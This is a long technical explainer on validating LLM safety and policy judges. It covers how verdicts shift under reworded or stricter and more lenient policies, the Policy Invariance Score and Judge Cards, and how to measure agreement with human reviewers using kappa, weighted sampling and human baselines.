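GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict after roughly 8% of the rewrites, and Claude Haiku after about 4%. These raw counts overstate GPT-5.4-mini's sensitivity to wording, because identical reruns would produce nearly all of its changes through jitter alone. The remaining excess of 1.1% isn't statistically significant. Claude Haiku hardly ever changes its verdict on a rerun, so most of its changes come from the rewording. This doesn't make GPT-5.4-mini the more dependable judge, since two of its runs on the same prompt disagree about one time in fifteen.

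Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. The 95% interval around DeepSeek's 9.1% runs from 3.2% to 14.6%, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The change of voice had the largest effect on Gemini. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) also uses a repeated identical run as its baseline, and reports a related weakness in judges that give numerical scores. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversing the numbers on the scale while keeping the description of each level never raised agreement above the baseline and often lowered it.

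This subtraction can give a negative excess flip rate even when the rewording clearly affected the judge. Suppose a judge answers "violates" in 70% of runs under the original wording and in every run under the new one. Two runs under the original wording disagree 42% of the time, but a run under the original and a run under the new wording disagree only 30% of the time, so the excess flip rate is −12 points. Liao and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of rule sets by averaging the noise of both procedures. Here the baseline would be 21%, the mean of 42% and 0%, and the excess would be 9 points.

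This may matter for GPT-5.4-mini. Its excess of 1.1% combines results from two benchmarks, 3.2% on ASSEBench and −2.9% on R-Judge, and both intervals exclude zero. Weng and colleagues attribute the negative figure to higher jitter on R-Judge. But if wording had no effect, higher jitter would raise both numbers in the subtraction equally and leave an excess of about zero.

Checking the direction of the flips can reveal effects that the subtraction misses. In another experiment, the researchers added irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number and a review date. DeepSeek changed 5.0% of its verdicts, no more than its usual jitter. But nine of the ten changes went from "safe" to "unsafe", whereas jitter should cause changes in both directions about equally often. The researchers suspect that the official-looking details made the policy seem stricter.

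A developer also needs enough cases to detect an effect. Weng and colleagues calculate that, with 5% jitter, about 185 cases give an 80% chance of detecting an excess of five points, and about 477 give the same chance of detecting an excess of three.

### From strict to lenient

For the other half of the test, Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient version of the same six criteria. The strict version uses phrases such as "no exceptions" and tells the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient version requires clear and significant harm for an "unsafe" verdict and tells the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

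On the help desk, a strict clause 1 might forbid anything that a person could read as personal dosage advice, while a lenient one might forbid only a direct instruction about how much to take. "Halve your tablets tonight" violates both versions, and an explanation of what a milligram is complies with both. "Many people your age find half a tablet enough" violates only the strict version. When one version replaces the other, a good judge changes its verdict only on that last reply.

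The table gives the results on 200 cases from ASSEBench, a benchmark introduced in *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Each case has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues call a case clear if its two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ.

| Judge | Verdicts changed | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Changed on clear cases | Changed on ambiguous cases |
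|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 | not reported | not reported |

Of 516 changes, 515 went in the expected direction, which jitter couldn't explain. The judges' verdicts therefore depended on at least the policy's strictness. Weng and colleagues' own data also count against their conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless edits "with comparable strength". DeepSeek changed 70.5% of its verdicts when the policy became lenient, while its largest excess from a meaning-preserving rewrite was 9.1%. Meaningless edits do affect some judges, but much less than meaningful ones.

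The columns for clear and ambiguous cases suggest that a judge can become more lenient when the policy does, as it should, but change far too many verdicts. On clear cases, the human labels are the same under both standards, so switching from strict to lenient shouldn't change the verdict. The judges changed 30% to 68% of these verdicts. On ambiguous cases, where the human labels do change, the judges changed only 34% to 78%. DeepSeek changed 102 of 150 clear verdicts, apparently because it became lenient about nearly everything. The comparison is imperfect because the annotators' two standards weren't the same texts as Weng and colleagues' two policies.

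Measuring whether a judge's verdicts change by the right amount when strictness changes requires labels for each level of strictness. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides them in its FlexBench benchmark. Annotators sorted 4,000 items into five levels of severity. The strict standard allows only benign items, the moderate standard also allows low-severity items, and the loose standard also allows moderate-severity items. When GPT-5 was prompted with each standard in turn, its F1 was more than 8% lower under its worst standard than under its best.

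Part of GPT-5's drop may come from the use of F1, which falls as violations become rarer even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Half the items are unsafe under the strict standard, but only a quarter are under the loose one. A judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant items under both standards would score 0.90 on the strict one and 0.82 on the loose one. Reporting missed violations and false alarms separately would show how much of the drop reflects worse judgment.

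Ding and colleagues propose that the judge give each item a risk score from 0 to 100 and that the platform set the cut-off, for example 20 for strict and 60 for loose. Relaxing the standard can then never turn a "safe" verdict into an "unsafe" one. This works when policies differ only in how much risk they tolerate. It wouldn't help with a new exception for medicine labels, which makes one kind of reply acceptable without changing the tolerance for any other.

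Other evidence on changing a policy is less favourable to judges. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they rarely adjusted their verdicts to a definition of safety that contradicted what they had learned in training. They point out that Weng and colleagues tried only one kind of change, on four judges (five in the later revision). The two findings may be compatible, because a judge can follow an instruction to lean towards "safe" and still not apply a new definition of what is harmful. A developer should therefore test the specific changes the platform might make as well as a general change of tone.

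### Flips on clear cases

Weng and colleagues also check whether the verdicts that flip after rewording are on cases that people find ambiguous, as they should be. The paper calls a flip unreasonable if it happens on a clear case after one of the three certified rewrites. For the four small judges, unreasonable flips made up 18% to 43% of all flips from all five rewrites.

In one clear case, an agent republished public-health material, and the human labels were "safe" under both standards. DeepSeek answered "safe" in all three runs under the original policy, and again under the version with its voice changed. It answered "unsafe" under the synonym rewrite and under the version with the exceptions moved to the front, because the agent hadn't verified permission to use copyrighted text. One could argue for either verdict, but the verdict shouldn't depend on where the policy puts its exceptions.

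Weng and colleagues acknowledge that moving an exception forward may make an obligation more prominent, so they treat 18–43% as an upper bound. Without that rewrite, the share is 15–34%.

GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips, yet 31% of its flips were unreasonable. Of these two measures, only the excess flip rate subtracts jitter, so most of the unreasonable flips may be changes that identical reruns would also have produced. The share of unreasonable flips also depends on the mix of cases. For the other judges tested with Sol's 200-case set-up, two thirds of the ASSEBench cases were clear, and three of the five rewrites were certified. If Sol had the same mix and its flips fell at random, about 40% of them (⅔ × ⅗) would count as unreasonable. Its 31% is below that, so it is weak evidence that rewording affects Sol's verdicts on clear cases.

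The mix of cases also affects comparisons between judges. Half of GPT-5.4-mini's ASSEBench cases were clear, so random flips would give it a share of 30%. Its actual share was 18% and DeepSeek's was 43%, but random flips would also give different shares on the two judges' sets.

The excess flip rate on clear cases alone is a better measure, because it removes jitter and doesn't depend on how many ambiguous cases are in the set. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini's readable answers, all significantly above zero. The first three judges are nearly the same by this measure.

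### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score. E is the excess flip rate after certified rewrites, with negative values counted as zero. D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction, and U is the share of flips that are unreasonable:

score = 1 − 5 × [0.4 × E + 0.3 × (1 − D) + 0.3 × U], or 0 if the result is negative

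A score of 0.8 or more is "robust", 0.6 to 0.8 "moderate", 0.4 to 0.6 "fragile", and anything lower "unreliable". For DeepSeek, E is 0.035, D is 1 and U is 0.43, so the score is 1 − 5 × (0.014 + 0 + 0.129), or about 0.28.

The weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 are the researchers' estimate of how much each failure matters, and they acknowledge that nobody has checked the weights against real consequences. They chose the multiplier of 5 so that the worst result would land near zero. The multiplier affects the labels but not the ranking. With a multiplier of 2, DeepSeek would score 0.71 and move from "unreliable" to "moderate".

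In practice the score mostly measures U. DeepSeek loses 0.72, of which 0.65 comes from unreasonable flips and only 0.07 from excess flips. Sol has no excess flips, but it loses enough from U to score 0.54 and be labeled "fragile". Because U is a share of flips rather than of all verdicts, a good judge that rarely flips can still score badly. A judge that changed three verdicts in a thousand, two of them unreasonably, would score zero.

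The formula also leaves out how many verdicts change between the strict and lenient policies. A judge that ignored the policy in every case except one, and changed that verdict in the right direction, would have a perfect D. If it never flipped a verdict after a rewrite, and U counted as zero, its score would be 1, even though the strictness half is supposed to catch such a judge.

The scores were not stable either. Weng and colleagues later repeated the test on the four small judges and also tried a second policy with a different structure. Gemini's score is a range because many of its answers were unreadable. The lower figure counts every unreadable answer after a certified rewrite as a flip.

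| Judge | Original policy | Original policy, measured again | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.03 to 0.41 | 0.14 to 0.43 | 0.45 to 0.65 |

DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48 under the same policy. The researchers suggest that the providers may have updated their models in between, though chance could also have contributed. Under the second policy, DeepSeek scored highest among the judges with a single figure. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess flip rate of the four under the original policy but the highest under the second, at 6.1%. A ranking from somebody else's policy is therefore a poor reason to choose a judge for the help desk.

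The separate components are more useful than a single combined number because they suggest different repairs. If jitter is high, the developer can run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. If moving an exception changes verdicts, the developer can settle on one wording and avoid editing it casually. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) goes further by converting the criteria into a locked specification and adjusting the scores afterwards, which made the scores less sensitive to rewording and reordering than those from methods that use the raw text. If too many verdicts change with strictness, the developer needs labelled cases at each level of strictness.

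For this reason, Weng and colleagues publish the score as part of a Judge Card, which lists the components separately. The card also records the model version, the date, the policy, the cases, the settings, the number of reruns and any unreadable answers. It includes the strict-to-lenient flip rate, which the score's formula omits, so that readers can spot a judge that hardly responds to the policy.

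A card with excellent figures doesn't show whether the verdicts are right, because neither the excess flip rate nor the direction of the flips uses a reference label. A judge can make the same mistakes under every wording. Making judges more consistent doesn't necessarily make their verdicts more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used a procedure without human labels to clarify grading criteria, and the judges then agreed more with one another but not more with people.

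## Measuring agreement with human reviewers

A judge can respond correctly to every change in a policy and still disagree with people's verdicts. To measure human-aligned accuracy, the developer has to give fresh cases to independent reviewers and count how often the judge agrees with them. The result depends on which cases they review and on what counts as agreement.

### Setting up the comparison

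The cases should come from actual use, after the developer has finished tuning the judge. A reply invented to test the dosage clause will probably be clearer than the ones the help desk sends. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend "silent mode" evaluation, in which the judge runs on live cases but nobody treating the patients sees its output. They note that most evidence in healthcare comes from archived cases and benchmarks.

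Reviewers need to know the policy well, or their disagreements with the judge may only mean that they forgot a clause. They should give their own verdict before seeing the judge's. At least two reviewers should judge each case separately, so the developer can measure how often people disagree with each other.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM judge's decisions with those of human experts. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, checks whether formulas proposed by AI models meet a list of scientific requirements. Five researchers with scientific training relabelled 135 of its decisions in shuffled order, without seeing the judge's label or which model proposed the formula. The sample contained 15 decisions on formulas from each of nine models, spread evenly across the judge's range of scores so that rare scores were well represented.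 Cohen's kappa was 0.82 between the judge and the experts' majority label, and 0.82 to 0.91 between pairs of experts.

### Individuals, a majority or an adjudicated label

In the earlier example of the woman with poor kidneys, two of three nurses answered "violates" and the judge answered "complies". A developer who required agreement with at least one expert would count the judge's verdict as correct, even though it disagreed with the majority. Over many cases, the choice of standard can greatly change the measured agreement. Li and colleagues cite a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

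A judge usually agrees more often with a majority vote than with one reviewer, because the vote cancels some individual mistakes. Suppose every case has a correct verdict and three reviewers each reach it 90% of the time, independently of one another. Any two of them agree on 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), and the majority of all three is correct on 97.2%. A judge as accurate as one reviewer would agree with an individual on 82% of cases and with the majority on about 88%. Comparing that 88% with the reviewers' 82% would make an equally accurate judge look better than the reviewers.

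Mukherjee and colleagues found this effect in real scores. They measured correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. On one criterion, LLM judges had an average correlation of 0.418 with individual raters but 0.519 with the average of three raters. The raters correlated with one another at 0.474, so the judges seemed worse than people when compared with individual raters and better when compared with the average. To correct for this, the researchers held out one rater and compared both that rater and the judge with the average of the other two.

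The same effect raises the formula judge's kappa of 0.82, because the judge was compared with the experts' majority verdict, while the experts were compared with one another. Huang, Liu and colleagues also compared judges with single experts, which is fairer, and the judges still did well. Across this score and two others validated the same way, kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 between a judge and a single expert, and from 0.62 to 0.91 between two experts.

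An adjudicated label is one that the reviewers agree on after discussion, or that a senior reviewer chooses when they disagree. Adjudication works well when a reviewer may have overlooked something, such as chest pain mentioned at the end of a long message. But the final label hides the original disagreement, so a case that split the nurses looks the same as one they all found obvious. The developer should therefore keep the individual verdicts as well. The adjudicator shouldn't see the judge's verdict either.

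### Five measures from one table

Suppose reviewers find 50 violations in 1,000 help-desk cases. The judge finds 25 of them and raises 25 false alarms.

| | Judge: violates | Judge: complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: violates | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Reviewers: complies | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four measures come straight from these counts:

raw agreement = (cases with the same verdict) ÷ (all cases) = 950 ÷ 1,000 = 95%

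sensitivity = (violations the judge found) ÷ (all violations) = 25 ÷ 50 = 50%

specificity = (compliant cases the judge passed) ÷ (all compliant cases) = 925 ÷ 950 = 97.4%

precision = (correct flags) ÷ (all flags) = 25 ÷ 50 = 50%

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. It asks how often the judge and the reviewers would agree if each kept the same overall rate of "violates" but assigned verdicts at random. Here both answer "violates" 5% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905. Then:

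κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

The next table compares this judge with one that always answers "complies" and with a more cautious one that finds 45 violations but raises 81 false alarms.

| Judge | Raw agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 50% | 97.4% | 50% | 0.47 |
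| Always "complies" | 95% | 0% | 100% | undefined | 0 |
| Cautious | 91.4% | 90% | 91.5% | 35.7% | 0.47 |

Unlike raw agreement, kappa distinguishes the original judge from one that never flags anything. But kappa is the same for the original and cautious judges, even though the original misses 25 violations and the cautious judge misses five. If missing an emergency is much worse than checking 56 more false alarms, the help desk should choose the cautious judge, despite its lower agreement. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate all these measures.

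### Oversampling violations and weighting the results

Violations are rare, so a random sample contains few of them. Suppose the original judge runs on 20,000 replies and flags 1,000. Reviewers who checked 580 replies at random would expect about 29 violations. Suppose they instead check 200 of the flagged replies and 380 of the 19,000 that the judge passed, choosing randomly within each group. They find 100 violations among the flagged replies and 10 among the passed ones.

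Counted directly, the judge found 100 of 110 violations, a sensitivity of 91%. That is badly wrong, because the sample contains far too many flagged replies. To correct for this, the developer weights each case by the number of replies it represents:

weight = (replies in the group) ÷ (replies reviewed in the group)

Each flagged reply counts as 5 (1,000 ÷ 200) and each unflagged reply as 50 (19,000 ÷ 380). The weighted totals are 500 violations found and 500 missed, so the sensitivity is 50%. Weighting also raises raw agreement from 81% to 95%.

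The weighted estimate is still imprecise because only ten cases represent all 500 missed violations. The Wilson interval for 10 out of 380 runs from 1.4% to 4.8%, which would put the sensitivity between about 36% and 65%. The developer could make the estimate more precise by having reviewers check more replies that the judge passed, especially ones that a keyword search or a second model marks as suspicious. The suspicious replies need their own group and weight.

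Huang, Liu and colleagues sampled evenly across the judge's scores but didn't weight the results. They say their figures describe the judge's reliability on that sample, which deliberately includes borderline cases, not its average agreement across the benchmark.

### High agreement with a low kappa

Kappa can be very low even when people hardly ever disagree. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 analyse cases about freedom of expression from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students marked whether each analysis contained each of the four steps of the court's test. They agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14. (This is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, and it measures agreement among the students, not with an LLM judge.)

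The steps were nearly always present, so the students would have agreed almost as often by chance. The published figures imply that only 13 of their 720 marks were "no", which makes chance agreement 96.45%. Actual agreement was 96.94%, so agreement corrected for chance is (96.94 − 96.45) ÷ (100 − 96.45), or about 0.14.

Raina and colleagues call the low kappa an artifact of this imbalance, and they are right that it doesn't mean the students often disagreed. But the same figures imply that the three students never all marked the same step as missing. The study therefore provides good evidence that they agree when a step is present, but almost none that they would agree when one is absent. A developer with the same problem needs to show reviewers more of the rare cases, because no other statistic can supply the missing evidence.

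The imbalance also raises the agreement rates of the LLM judges in the study. Three of them matched the students' labels on 96% to 98% of the steps, but a rater who always answered "yes" would have matched the majority on 238 of 240 (99%). Similarly, GPT-5.4 predicted the court's rulings with 77% to 82% accuracy, depending on the prompt, but predicting a violation every time would have been 77% accurate.

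### The human baseline

Human reviewers disagree about some cases, so a judge's agreement with them should be compared with how often they agree with one another (the human baseline), rather than with 100%. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline in *EUDAIMONIA* for a benchmark that checks chatbots' replies against a written code of social behaviour. Among other things, the code forbids flattering users and claiming to have a human life. Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether a reply breaks the code.

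Six annotators, working in pairs, labelled 90 replies, so each reply received two human labels. The two annotators agreed on 88.9% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.76. The judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

The annotators disagreed on ten replies. A judge that answers yes or no must disagree with exactly one annotator on each of these, so even a perfect judge could have agreed with individual annotators only 94.4% of the time. The reported percentages also imply that the judge contradicted both annotators on 7 of the 80 replies on which they agreed. Those seven are the most useful to read, since disagreement between the annotators can't explain them.

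The judge is close to the human baseline, but 90 replies are too few to measure the gap precisely. The interval around the annotators' 88.9% runs from 81% to 94%, and the three pairs ranged from 83.3% to 96.7%.

In a second study, the researchers used 180 new replies, 20 for each of the code's nine requirements. The table gives the results overall and for four of the requirements.

| Requirement | Annotators with one another | Judge with annotators |
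|---|---|---|
| No invented personal information | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| No artificially human speech | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| No tactics to prolong the conversation | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| No unsolicited flattery | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| All nine | 86.7% | 82.2% |

Overall, kappa was 0.73 between annotators and 0.65 between the judge and annotators. The judge scored 82.5% on both human speech and prolonging the conversation. On human speech, the annotators disagreed so often that no judge could have scored above 87.5%. But they agreed on 95% of replies about prolonging the conversation, so their disagreements can't explain most of the judge's disagreements with them there. The flattery result is worse still, which is a reason to collect more cases, since 20 replies per requirement are too few for a precise estimate.

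The study's design may have favoured Claude Opus 4.6, because the researchers revised the written criteria until its verdicts matched their own reading, and the annotators came from their research group. On the same 180 replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with annotators 79.4% of the time and GPT-5.4 71.7%. A developer who switches models therefore has to repeat the comparison, even with the same policy and reviewers. These agreement rates do not show how close to the baseline a judge must be to replace a reviewer.

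### Why agreement rates from different studies don't compare

Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used LLM judges. Across the 13 studies whose judge-expert agreement rates they compare, the rates ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. These results don't establish 0.83 as the normal agreement rate for a medical judge.

The tasks were very different. In the study with the lowest rate, GPT-5.2 chose among four labels for how one biomedical term relates to another. In the study with the highest rate, four models together scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. Even a small change to a task can affect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts.

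The mix of labels also affects how raw agreement and kappa compare. One healthcare study reported a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, while the help-desk judge in the 1,000-case table has a higher raw agreement (0.95) but a lower kappa (0.47). An agreement of 0.83 is hard to interpret without knowing how often human experts agree with one another. It would be excellent if they agreed on 80% of the cases, but poor if they agreed on 95%.

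Li and colleagues don't combine the results into a single estimate, because the studies differ in task, model, criteria and validation method. Differences in scores between studies may come from study design rather than the judges' ability.

### Agreement among models

Models may agree on a verdict because it is right or because they share the same mistakes. Running several models on a case is cheaper than hiring several reviewers, and developers sometimes take agreement among the models as a sign that their verdicts are right. To separate the two explanations, Mukherjee and colleagues compared agreement between models, between people, and between models and people on the same items.

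The study's main comparison used 1,182 AI-written answers in eight Indian languages to questions about health, finance and everyday life. Three people and five LLM judges rated each answer on three criteria. Acceptable language and hallucinations were subjective criteria, while task quality was verifiable because raters could check whether the answer met the task's constraints. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

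| Criterion | Models with models | People with people | Models with people | Share of the human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

A developer who checked only whether the models agreed with one another on the subjective criteria would have seen no problem. On task quality, the models agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with one another. When the researchers held out one rater and used the average of the other two as the target, the best single model came slightly closer to the target than the held-out rater on task quality, but no model beat the held-out rater on either subjective criterion.

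Averaging the models' scores helps, but not enough to match the held-out person on the subjective criteria. Mukherjee and colleagues report their results as angles, and the correlations given here are the cosines of those angles. On task quality, the average of five models correlated with the target at about 0.63, compared with 0.55 for the held-out person. On acceptable language, the correlations were 0.38 for the models and 0.43 for the person, and on hallucinations they were 0.41 and 0.44. They extrapolate that averaging even an unlimited number of similar models would stay just below the human level on these last two criteria.

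This is evidence that models do better on verifiable criteria, but there was only one such criterion, so something else about it could explain the difference. The gap between model consensus and agreement with people was large in Bengali and almost zero in Telugu. Some of the five models, such as GPT-4, are old, and newer ones might do better.

On a second benchmark, of health advice in three Indian languages, the models judged which of two answers was better. Kappa was 0.445 between models and 0.128 between models and people. The dataset doesn't identify individual annotators, so nobody can check how much people agreed with one another.

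Judges that apply a written code can also agree with each other more than with people. For the rule against flattery, Huang, Zhu and colleagues report kappas of 0.68 to 0.82 between pairs of models, but only 0.33 to 0.44 between models and annotators. The annotators had a kappa of 0.76 with one another. The figures involving annotators come from only 20 replies, while the models judged thousands. Still, a developer who had only the models' verdicts would probably have concluded that the models judge flattery well.

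The court-case study gives less clear results. The law students and three LLM judges also rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had carried out each legal step. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. The models' correlations with the students' average rating ranged from 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent but poor substitutes for people.

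However, the students' average is itself an unreliable target. If 0.09 is the reliability of one student's ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of three:

(3 × 0.09) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

A judge that perfectly tracked what the students' ratings had in common would then have a correlation of only √0.23, or about 0.48, with their average rating. This rough calculation suggests that disagreement among the students accounts for much of the weak correlation.

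A developer can still use several models to decide which cases to send to reviewers, because disagreements between the models point to uncertain verdicts. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree, since any mistakes the models share will be among those.

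## Why an accurate judge can still disagree with people

A judge can match 95% of its reference labels and still disagree with human reviewers on 20% of cases. This happens when the labels differ from the reviewers' verdicts, because a judge that learns the labels well also learns those differences.

### How large the gap can be

Let a be the share of cases on which the judge matches the reference labels, and h the share on which those labels match the reviewers' verdicts, measured on the same cases. If only two verdicts are possible, the judge and the reviewers agree whenever both match the label. They also agree whenever both differ from it, because only one other verdict is left. Let x be the share of cases on which both differ from the label. Both match it on a share of a + h − 1 + x, so:

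judge–human agreement = a + h − 1 + 2x

The overlap x is at most the smaller of 1 − a and 1 − h. It is at least zero, or 1 − a − h if that is positive. These limits give the range:

|a + h − 1| ≤ judge–human agreement ≤ 1 − |a − h|

If the judge's departures from the labels are independent of the reviewers' departures, x is (1 − a)(1 − h), and:

judge–human agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

Suppose the help desk has 200 labelled cases. The judge differs from the labels on 10 of them (a = 0.95), and the reviewers differ on 30 (h = 0.85). If these cases don't overlap, the judge and the reviewers disagree on 40 cases and agree on 80%. If the judge's 10 are all among the reviewers' 30, they disagree on only 20 and agree on 90%. If the errors are independent, they overlap on 1.5 cases on average, and the expected agreement is 81.5%.

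The judge's and reviewers' errors are probably not independent in practice, because a borderline case can lead both away from the label. These shared errors raise agreement towards 90%. When the judge repeats an error in the labels, its verdict counts as correct in a but does not increase agreement with people. A judge that matched every label would agree with the reviewers on exactly 85% of cases, so tuning the judge from 95% accuracy to 100% could lower its agreement with people from 90% to 85%.

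With a third verdict, such as "unsure", the judge and the reviewers can both differ from the label and still disagree with each other, so the formula for independent errors would overestimate how often they agree.

### Labels and reviewers that depart from the policy

If a model wrote the labels, h may be low because the model has habits that people don't share. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns of "meta-evaluation drift", in which models that evaluate one another become more consistent while moving away from human judgment.

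In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) developed an AI facilitator for group discussions and used an LLM judge to decide which of two proposed interventions was better. With their first rubric, the judge's kappa with human annotators was only 0.29. A language model used that judge's feedback to write rules for the facilitator, and one rule made the facilitator speak each time a fixed number of turns had passed, a schedule no annotator had endorsed. A new judge trained on the first judge's labels would have learned the same preference.

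Annotators can also apply a standard that isn't in the written policy. Liu and colleagues read the cases where their judge and the annotators disagreed, and found that the annotators first considered the state of the conversation, such as whether it had stalled. The rubric didn't include this step, so the judge had no instruction to take it.

Sometimes the annotators have less information than the judge. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether messages written by AI agents leaked private details or left out something the task needed. The annotators saw two candidate messages but not the emails and other records the agent had read, so they mostly spotted omissions by comparing the two messages. A judge that reads the records could find an omission that no annotator could have noticed.

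### Clauses with more than one fair reading

Even a reviewer who follows the policy closely may reach a different verdict from the judge, because some clauses support both verdicts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five open-weight models judged real chatbot conversations under one rule at a time. For 20 of the rules, the models did not all agree on more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they did not all agree on over 85% of them.

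A single dissenting model out of five is enough to break consensus. If each model independently strayed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, the panel would lack consensus on half the conversations. For the panel to lack consensus on 85% of them, each model would have to stray about 32% of the time, which is harder to dismiss as noise. The study shows that models read these rules differently, but it doesn't measure how often people would disagree. All five models leaned towards broad readings by default, and human reviewers may not.

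He and colleagues also tried telling all five models how to read a rule, for instance narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. On the five rules with the most disagreement, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, without such guidance. The best instruction depended on the rule. A developer can add such an instruction to a policy, but should test its effect on each clause of the policy.

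*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases in which a rater may consider more than one answer correct. Ordinary labelling hides this because each rater has to pick one answer. Suppose ten nurses review the reply to the woman with poor kidneys, and seven pick "complies" and three pick "violates". All ten may be sure of their answers, or all ten may think either verdict is fair, with seven leaning towards "complies". A judge that answers "violates" loses a point in both cases, even though every nurse in the second case would accept its verdict.

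The remedy is to let raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable, or to add the option "either verdict is fair". Guerdan and colleagues prove that without such an option, one can't tell from the votes which verdicts the raters would accept, even if the raters make no mistakes. In their simulations, one rating per case with the extra option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

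This can change which judge looks best. The first version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* compared five LLM judges on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One answer option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed best with the majority label and came closest to people's decisions about which comments to remove. At 30%, it still agreed best with the majority label but matched only 55% of those decisions, while Mistral Small matched 84%.

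These models are old and the 30% is an assumption, but the votes alone weren't enough to determine which judge to use. The alternative measures weren't always safer. If nobody who chose the combined answer would have accepted "toxic", Mistral Small scored best on a measure based on acceptable answers but matched only 6% of the decisions.

### New cases and changing criteria

A judge tuned to one group's verdicts may disagree with people on a different kind of case. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained judges to rate the toxicity of an online shop's chatbot as human annotators did. They then tested the judges on ToxiGen, a dataset of isolated statements with no shop or customer. For the Llama 3.1 8B judge, Krippendorff's alpha with the human ratings was about 0.75 on the chatbot's replies and 0.41 on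 ToxiGen. Different people had rated ToxiGen, so some of the drop may come from a different human standard rather than from unfamiliar cases. Tuning still helped, since three of the four untuned judges had negative alphas on ToxiGen.

The reviewers can also change their standard during a single round of labelling. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that uses people's grades on a sample of a model's outputs to choose automatic evaluators. The study found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria, which it calls "criteria drift". Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them down in advance.

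A nurse grading help desk replies might pass every reply that quotes the dose on a packet until she reaches the case of the woman with poor kidneys. After that, she flags any reply that quotes a standard dose to someone with a medical condition. Her early and late verdicts follow different rules, so no judge can match both by applying one policy. To check whether her criteria have changed, the developer can slip some of the early cases back in at the end and compare her verdicts. If most of the changes go in one direction, her criteria have probably drifted, while scattered changes suggest inattention.

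### Sorting the disagreements

The same disagreement can call for a different judge, better-trained reviewers or a different policy, so somebody has to read the cases. The following procedure sorts them:

1. Collect the cases on which the judge and the reviewers disagree, along with a random sample on which they agree, in case both are wrong.
2. Give each case to two adjudicators who know the policy and haven't reviewed the case. Show them both verdicts and the reason for each, without revealing which one came from the judge. The adjudicators should work separately.
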